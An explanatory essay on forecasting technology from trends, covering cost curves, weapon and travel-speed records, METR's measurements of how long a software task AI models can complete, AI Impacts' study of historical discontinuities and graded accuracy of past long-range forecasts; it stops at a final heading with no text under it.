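The laws perform similarly because output tends to grow exponentially. Suppose total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The cost then falls by about 10.6 per cent a year, and both laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts would differ only if the growth of output changed suddenly, which is rare in the data.

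The difference still matters to a government considering subsidising a technology. If Wright's law describes a cause, building more now will make later units cheaper, but if costs fall with time anyway, the government would do better to wait. Falling costs could also be what raises production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They assumed that each technology's cost would fall as people built more of it. They concluded that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the present energy system. The savings would be smaller if building more lowers costs by less than they assumed.

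In 2,905 projections from energy models, the cost of solar power was expected to fall by an average of 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection was above 6 per cent. The actual fall was about 15 per cent a year. Extending the 10 per cent annual fall of earlier decades would also have given too low a figure, but a much closer one than the energy models gave.

### Eight centuries of small arms

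Farmer and Lafond followed the costs of separate products. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, looked for a trend that continues when one kind of device replaces another. The three US Army researchers collected data on more than 120 weapons that a single foot soldier can use, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single measure rose steadily. The energy of the projectile, for example, went up and down over the centuries. They therefore combined four measures into one score:

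score = 0.0000011 × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is the speed of the projectile in metres per second, D is the effective range in metres, M is the projectile's mass in kilograms, and R is the number of shots per minute. The logarithm of the score, to base 10, roughly follows a curve that gets steeper with time:

log score = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

The table below applies both formulas to some of the weapons that Kott and colleagues list.

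| Weapon | Year | Log score | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Handgonne (an early hand-held gun) | 1350 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The switch from bows to guns was a change in kind, because gunpowder replaced muscle power, but weapons' scores kept rising over the centuries. An archer who extended the trend could have predicted much better weapons without knowing anything about rifles.

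But the archer could not have learned from the curve which weapon to expect. The handgonne of 1350 had a third of the longbow's range, fired one shot every two minutes, and scored only about a sixth as high. Someone looking for the weapon that would continue the trend would have had good reason to reject the gun. Forecasters who look only at the current leader on a chart will miss technologies that start out worse and later overtake it.

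The trend may also be less regular than it looks. Kott and colleagues chose the exponents in the score and the shape of the curve together, so that the scores would fit the curve as closely as possible. They are open about this and do not claim that the score measures how good a weapon is. When they fitted the exponents only to data from before 1800 or 1900 and forecast the later weapons, the average error was about 11 per cent. This must be the error in the logarithm of the score, because several weapons in the table miss the curve by a factor of two or more. For a modern rifle, an error of that size would put the score off by a factor of more than four.

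On two of the three measures of fit, the smooth curve does slightly worse than a description in which weapons improved at one steady rate until 1832 and at a faster one afterwards. Kott and colleagues preferred the smooth curve, partly because it is simpler. The choice matters to a forecaster because the smooth curve suggests that progress will keep accelerating, while the other description suggests that the rate changed once, around the time of several major inventions in firearms.

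The smooth curve predicts a score for 2050 about six times that of the best present weapon. To check this, Kott and colleagues added up the gains from improvements that armies were already working on and reached almost the same total. About two-thirds of it came from computers that help soldiers aim. They assumed that no major discontinuity would occur, so their check does not test whether soldiers in 2050 will still carry guns. If soldiers relied on small explosive drones instead, the most important weapon might be missing from the chart, because the study counts only weapons that fire projectiles.

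### Faster than light by 2032

The record for human travel speed is the best-known example of a trend that failed to continue. In 1947 the American test pilot Chuck Yeager flew at about 700 miles an hour, and in 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 miles an hour on their way back from the Moon. The record had risen by about 17.6 per cent a year. At that rate, people would travel faster than light by about 2032.

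Some writers of the time did extend such curves upwards, including the American engineer G. Harry Stine in his 1961 essay *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*. No crew has travelled much faster than Apollo 10's did more than half a century ago.

Physics explains part of this. No object can reach the speed of light, and energy becomes a problem long before that, because doubling a spacecraft's speed takes about four times as much. The 1969 record also depended on the destination, since a spacecraft falling back to Earth from the Moon arrives at about 25,000 miles an hour. Going much faster would have required a more distant destination or a reason to make the trip more quickly. The United States had set out to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and once it had done so, governments saw little reason to send people farther. Nobody went beyond low Earth orbit for decades after 1972.

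Airline passengers had more reason to want speed, but most would not pay much for it. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at nearly 600 miles an hour, and most airliners today cruise at about that speed or slightly slower. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and many countries banned it from flying supersonically over land because of the noise. Airlines competed on fares instead. Someone tracking ticket prices would have seen progress continue long after speed levelled off.

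A forecaster in 1950 could have known about the speed of light and the energy needed for faster travel. It was harder to know what passengers would pay for or what governments would want after reaching the Moon. Physical limits are therefore often easier to check than demand, but a trend can level off far below them.

Goals can also change while the product seems to stay the same. Nuclear electricity became more expensive in the United States while most of the products Farmer and Lafond studied became cheaper. They point out that safer and cleaner power costs more, so a power station built in 1985 was in some ways a different product from one built in 1965. For television sets, a record of prices alone misses much of the improvement in quality.

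American forecasters were slow to accept that nuclear costs were rising. Farmer and Lafond note that US cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. One surprise could explain a few years of errors, but forecasters who made the same mistake for decades must have been relying on a mistaken assumption.

The political scientist William Ascher called this habit of keeping an assumption after the evidence has turned against it "assumption drag" in *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978). American population forecasters, for example, went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun. Ascher found that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on the sophistication of its method. If he was right, a simple trend line with up-to-date assumptions can be more accurate than an elaborate model with old ones.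 The solar projections that Way and colleagues collected look like another example, with forecasters underestimating progress this time.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Artificial intelligence offers a current test of extending a trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes. If the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. At that rate, 110 minutes would have become about 5 hours by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put a model released that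 month at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's revised figures, used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), give a doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. By May 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

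Most of the criticism concerns what the line measures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so a rise from one to the other means little, though they do not dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that the lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. *How to game the METR plot* objects that one important part of the range contained only 14 tasks, mostly of kinds that AI companies train their models to do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that for tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time, the lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer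 than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The trend has held so far for software tasks that a computer can mark, but extending it to research in general is a different forecast, much as the speed of coaches and the speed of travellers became different forecasts after 1820.

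## How often do trends break, and can a break be seen coming?

A jump worth more than a century of earlier progress is rare in any one trend, but at least one is likely in fifty years across several dozen trends. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop. To help judge whether AI will improve abruptly, which might make it more dangerous, its researchers looked at how often other technologies had jumped. People could have forecast some of the jumps by watching rival technologies that were improving quickly but were not yet good enough to compete.

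### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers chose them. They collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching the web for abrupt graphs, and then looked for metrics with usable data. They measured each jump, or discontinuity, like this:

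discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year. Its last recorded value was 600, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The same calculation gives zero if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once.

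For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works on logarithms. Whether we assume a straight line or steady percentage growth can greatly change the result. The record speed for a steamship crossing the Atlantic was about 14 knots in 1858 and 26 knots in 1909. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots. That was about 330 years ahead of a straight line through the two ship records, but only about 106 years ahead of steady percentage growth. AI Impacts used many more ship records and put the jump at 351 years.

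The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

### Ten large jumps

The search found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

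| Event | Metric | Jump in years | New mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Arguable: stone on a new scale |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | No: a bigger ship |
| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes: electricity in place of ships |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | No: a better cable |
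| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | No: a bigger gun |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Yes: aeroplanes in place of ships |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | No: a longer, thinner deck |
| Nuclear bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for its weight | About 7,000 | Yes: nuclear energy in place of chemical |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes: a rocket in place of aircraft |
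| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | No: a better ceramic |

Grace did not settle how often a new kind of thing causes a jump. Only four of the ten events were clearly categorical changes, so a break in a trend does not necessarily involve a new mechanism.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, illustrate the difference. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. Earlier superconductors had been metals and alloys, but in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. Although this was the new kind of material, it was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend. The large jump came a year later, when a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin.

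A new mechanism can arrive without a jump of even ten years. The first jet-powered car to hold the land speed record was not far ahead of the trend, but soon afterwards the record was rising by 164 miles an hour each year instead of 1.8. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace made this count quickly and thinks someone should check it. If it is right, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect progress to be faster than it was before the jump.

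Some jumps happened mainly because someone was willing to pay for something extreme. Germany seems to have built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and accepted a small payload, poor accuracy and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to weigh about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The altitude of the gun's shells and the size of the ship were not the main purpose of these machines. Trends in product features of this kind averaged two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for the other trends. Someone who followed only scientific discoveries would have had no warning of the gun or the ship.

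On average, each trend had one large robust jump per thousand years. These jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of a trend's progress, so most progress came in smaller steps.

### A cable under the Atlantic

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took about nine days. In August of that year, a company led by the American businessman Cyrus Field completed a telegraph cable across the ocean floor. Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took about 16 hours to send. The cable failed within weeks. In 1865 the ship *Great Eastern* set out to lay another, but the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles, and no lasting cable was completed until 1866.

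AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jumps at 2,085 years for the first cable and 1,335 years for the second. Both figures assume a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily. The first cable could send a message of that length in roughly four hours, around fifty times faster than a ship.

The advantage shrank for longer messages. At six words an hour, a message of 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days, so a ship would have been just as fast. The first cable would have saved more than a week for a merchant who wanted only the price of cotton, but no time for a newspaper editor waiting for the full text of a long speech. The second cable sent about eight words a minute, fast enough to help the editor too.

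Engineers often judge a communication system by multiplying the amount of information it carries each second by the distance it carries it. The 1858 cable crossed an ocean but carried very little, so it was less remarkable by this measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in this quantity between 1840 and 2015. This result also depends on the assumed growth curve. The researchers assumed that the percentage growth rate was itself rising, but with a constant rate, optical fibre would be a jump of 27 years. In 2023 they added a note that the page contains uncorrected errors, though they think the conclusion probably still holds.

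Someone who followed land telegraphs would have been less surprised by the cable than someone who followed mail ships. Telegraphs had carried messages far faster than any ship since the 1840s, but only over land and short stretches of water. Their speed did not affect the Atlantic record until a cable crossed the ocean.

### Too short a range to count

Aeroplanes followed the same pattern. Grace's explanation of the 1919 jump can be set out in steps:

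1. Ships improved gradually. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, steamships took more than 10 days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s and about 6 by the 1870s. By 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 30 miles an hour.
2. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could also reach about 30 miles an hour, but it flew only hundreds of feet.
3. A non-stop flight across the Atlantic had to cover about 1,600 miles. Until an aeroplane could fly that far, its speed made no difference to the record.
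4. Meanwhile, aeroplanes gained speed much faster than ships did.
5. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Sixteen years of progress in aeroplane speed showed up in the Atlantic record all at once.

If the Wright brothers' aeroplane had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump was large because aeroplanes had so long to get faster before they had the range to cross. A forecaster in 1910 could therefore have predicted it from two trends, using the trend in range to estimate when aeroplanes would first cross and the trend in speed to estimate how far ahead of ships they would be by then.

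For the intercontinental missile, physics alone set a minimum size for the jump. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it is going fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at the best angle travels

range = v² ÷ g

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, v must be about 5 kilometres a second, and the missile's speed over the ground is then about 7,000 knots. When the Soviet R-7 first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

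AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* does not give an exact speed for the R-7, but the uncertainty hardly matters. The jump would represent less than a century of progress only if the missile had travelled at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres.

A forecaster in 1945 could have seen this coming. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles. A missile needed eight times that range to cross the Atlantic and so, by the formula, a little under three times the V-2's speed. That would make it far faster than any aircraft. The date of the first such missile was much harder to predict, because it depended on how much governments would spend on rockets.

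Picking the right rival is easier in hindsight. Many technologies improve quickly for a while and then stop short of the threshold, so a forecaster who watched all of them would have had many false alarms.

### Why there was no weak atomic bomb

Nuclear explosives came without this sort of warning. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Nobody had been setting off small nuclear explosions in the years before, so there was no trend to watch. Physics did provide a reason to expect a bomb, since Szilard had described a chain reaction in 1934.

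Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests two reasons why the jump was so large. First, nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. In the table Grace uses, the poorest nuclear source has more than 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel, which has 142 megajoules. Second, a bomb needs a critical mass, as Szilard had realised, so Grace thought engineers could not have started with a weak nuclear bomb and improved it, as they could with a slow aeroplane.

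One reader objected that small nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. This is a fair correction to the argument about critical mass, but the whole projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was still nearly 300 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The gap in energy therefore seems to be the better explanation, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also favours it.

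Even this jump disappears if the metric is the cost of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it shows no sign of a sudden gain. A planner who tracked only this cost would have missed a major change in weapons.

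### One trend or thirty-eight

If a trend has the same small chance p of a large jump every year, and trends jump independently of one another, then for n trends over t years

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 0.001, a single trend has about a 5 per cent chance of jumping in fifty years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The chance that at least one of 38 trends jumps in that time is about 85 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰⁰). The table also shows a lower rate of 0.0002 a year, which is roughly what AI Impacts found when it pooled all the years in all its trends.

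| Years ahead | One trend, p = 0.001 | 38 trends, p = 0.001 | One trend, p = 0.0002 | 38 trends, p = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 32% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 50 | 5% | 85% | 1% | 32% |
| 200 | 18% | Over 99% | 4% | 78% |

A forecaster can therefore reasonably predict the price of one product in fifty years by extending its trend, allowing for the ordinary errors that build up over time. But anyone describing the whole world in fifty years should expect at least one of the trends in the description to jump, without knowing which. These chances are only for very large jumps, and a new mechanism can take over without causing one, as jet engines did in record-breaking cars.

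The figures depend on several doubtful assumptions. The trends are not independent, since the 1919 flight caused a jump in both passenger speed and weapon speed. Counting ten events instead of 14 jumps lowers the 85 per cent figure to about 74 per cent. Nine of the ten events happened after 1800, so the rate has not been constant either. The lower rate in the table comes mostly from thousands of years of poor data about the ancient world, so it is probably too low for modern trends.

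The higher rate may be too high, because AI Impacts went looking for trends that had jumped. About a third of its trends had a large robust jump, and it treats this share as a loose upper limit for technology in general. To avoid this problem, Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four, or 8 per cent, would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. Although this sample is fairer, the judgments are weaker because Sempere made most of them after reading an encyclopedia article, without measuring anything.

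Sempere also guessed that technologies that ever have such a jump have about a 1 per cent chance of one each year. Multiplying this by the roughly one in ten chance that a technology is of that kind gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is encouraging but should not count for much, because both numbers are rough guesses.

The size of a jump can be just as uncertain as its frequency. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* assumes that ships had been growing along a straight line or by a steady percentage. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if the trend follows that pattern, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives a figure of about 40 years, but that is the time until somebody built a longer ship. The same article puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth one year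 ahead of the trend in round-the-world times if progress is measured in days saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in percentage reductions.

### Smooth technologies, jumping records

Some researchers doubt that technological performance ever jumps. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, wrote that "no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance". They pointed out that gradual progress can look like a leap if a technology is improving quickly and some records are missing. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which individual technologies improved at steady percentage rates over the long term.

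Missing data is a problem in the AI Impacts collection. Two eighteenth-century cotton gins, machines that separate cotton fibre from seeds, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but the researchers did not count either as robust because they think the jumps could easily be due to how little they know about earlier gins. Missing records seem much less likely to explain the jump from explosives twice as powerful as TNT to one 4,500 times as powerful.

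Most of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as one technology. Park and Magee define a technological domain as a group of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. By that definition, steamships and aeroplanes are separate domains, and each can improve smoothly. AI Impacts tracked the fastest Atlantic crossing by any means, and that record jumps when one domain takes over from another. Both findings can be true, and forecasting the record requires watching more than one domain.

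A commenter on Sempere's article made a more basic objection, that someone who digs far enough into the archives can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter argued that progress in shipbuilding may have been gradual in Europe, but hardly so for the Aztecs. A smooth graph therefore doesn't prove that people had time to prepare, though it is still useful to forecasters, who need a smooth line that somebody could have followed.

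### Bursts and quiet periods

The arithmetic above assumes that a jump is equally likely every year, and recent work suggests that progress is less even than that. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines record-breaking in nine fields, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and AI benchmarks. In all nine, most new records came in short bursts with unusually long gaps between them. The gaps, measured in attempts instead of years, follow a power law:

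chance of a gap of w attempts ∝ w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3

For long gaps of this kind, the longer people have waited, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. If γ is 2.5, people who have made 100 attempts without a record should expect to need about 200 more. A long quiet period doesn't mean a field is "due" for a breakthrough, and a field that has just had one is more likely than usual to have another soon. But these records can be of any size, and most would be far too small for AI Impacts to count as jumps.

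In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found a similar unevenness in about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of each year's products reached. They counted an advance whenever that level rose by more than about 26 per cent from one observation to the next. Of 63 periods of advance, 49 lasted a single year. On average, the first year of an advance accounted for 79 per cent of the gain over three years, partly because the method requires each three-year window to begin with a large gain.

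M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether anyone could have predicted the advances. For 204 capabilities, one model used only four facts about the leading products' history, such as the time since the last advance. Another added twenty facts about the wider market, including the number of products and the manufacturers' shares. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023. The extra facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. When the larger model gave an advance a 20 to 30 per cent chance, one happened only about 11 per cent of the time.

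An improvement of 26 per cent is much smaller than the jump from ships to aeroplanes. The catalogues contained no information about sales or research, and all twenty extra facts came from components already on sale. The test therefore could not show whether a forecaster would do better by watching a rival technology still too weak to compete, as aeroplanes were in 1910.

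## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Graders who check old technology forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead often find that between a third and a half came true. Scores for particular forecasters and collections range from 3 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Part of this variation comes from the forecasters, but much of it comes from how the graders chose the predictions and what they counted as a success.

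### Fewer than half

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. People with general technical expertise did at most slightly better than others, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Radio fits this pattern. Crookes described the device in 1892 but expected people to use it for private messages.

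The most famous list of the following generation appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. They named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities separately marked each innovation from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 simply wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" An innovation counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

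This rule is stricter than a majority vote. If seven judges gave an innovation a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the innovation would fail, even though seven judges thought it had arrived.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright suggested that forecasters did well on computers because computer costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

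The economist John Kay reread the list in the late 1990s and noticed the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be*. Kahn and Wiener were right about fax machines and suggested two-way pocket phones, but they also expected personal flying platforms, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. Kay regretted that they had been wrong about effective control of appetite and weight. Drugs that provide it came into wide use in the 2020s, as did battery-powered cars, which Kahn and Wiener had also expected. A grader today who counted every innovation that had arrived, however late, would therefore give the list a higher score than Albright's judges did.

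Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They followed the 100 innovations with 25 "less likely" ones, on which they would have accepted even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, they gave each one a chance of more than 83 per cent and should have got at least 83 right, not 45. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, accepts that forecasters of the time were overconfident but thinks this is a separate failing. A list of interesting predictions of which 45 per cent come true can still be useful to someone who knows that figure.

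### When the date counts

Another way to grade a forecast is to check whether the event happened near the predicted date. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of that date. A device forecast in 1990 to appear in 2000, for example, had to appear between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38 per cent of the study's forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with only 14 per cent of those with longer horizons. Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to come early as late, and that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

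Mullins (2018), one of the team, then applied the same rule to 761 forecasts, all of them long-range, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by United Nations bodies, NASA and research institutes. They covered population, economics, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Checkers could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35 per cent) had succeeded.

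The forecast horizon seemed to make no difference this time. The success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond 20 years. Mullins's technology forecasts alone had a success rate of 37 per cent, so the mix of subjects does not explain why these forecasts did so much better than the long-range ones in the earlier study.

Part of the reason for the steady success rate is that the rule gets easier as the horizon gets longer:

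years that count as a success = 1 + 2 × 0.3 × horizon

A ten-year forecast succeeds if the event happens within a 7-year window, and a thirty-year forecast succeeds if it happens within a 19-year window. To estimate how often a random guess would succeed, Mullins assumed that each event was certain to happen within a 59-year period, with every year equally likely. A guess would then succeed 7 times in 59, or 12 per cent of the time, at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty. Mullins compared every group with a single average of 21 per cent, and the forecasts at all three horizons did better than that. The ten-year group did nearly three times as well as the guessing rate for its own horizon, but the group beyond twenty years did only slightly better than the rate for its horizon.

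However, the estimate for random guessing is probably too high, because many predicted events never happen. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019), who had commissioned Mullins's study, did not find its baseline convincing. Overall, he concluded that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts.

### Trend lines against experts

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

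| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Trend lines appear to be three times as accurate as experts, but each result depends heavily on one document. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 come from the 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of its 28 forecasts right, and without it the success rate for quantitative trend analysis falls to 19 out of 52, or 37 per cent, about the same as for models.

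The documents also covered different kinds of question. United Nations statisticians used trend lines to forecast the size of urban and rural populations, which usually change gradually and have long records. RAND's experts considered developments such as household robots and general immunisation against disease, which had no trend to extend. Forecasters extrapolate trends where trends exist, so the method may score well partly because they use it on easier questions. We cannot tell from Mullins's figures whether trend lines would have been more accurate than the RAND experts on the questions those experts were asked.

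The grading rule also penalized the RAND experts when events happened much earlier than predicted. Mullins removed a few extreme cases, which left 19 predicted events that had happened, only 10 of them within the time allowed. On average, the 19 happened about six years earlier than the experts expected. If they predicted in 1964 that something would arrive in 1984, its arrival in 1975 counted as a failure, because the allowed period began in 1978. Some of their failures therefore came from being too cautious. In one case, they predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The checkers suspected that their own reading of the forecast was wrong.

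A fairer comparison gives every forecaster the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports on a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

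This is better evidence for trend lines than Mullins's table, but it covers only about three years. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions favor both simple rules.

Both groups of participants, specialists and superforecasters, expected too little of artificial intelligence and too much of climate technology. On average, specialists had given a 25 per cent chance to the results that AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 10 per cent. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, specialists had given 9 per cent and superforecasters 2 per cent. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist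 $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among specialists.

Superforecasters had made the same mistake about AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin in the first year and still underestimated it in the second, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

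Short contests have not so far shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how they rated humanity's risks up to 2100.

### Lenient and strict graders

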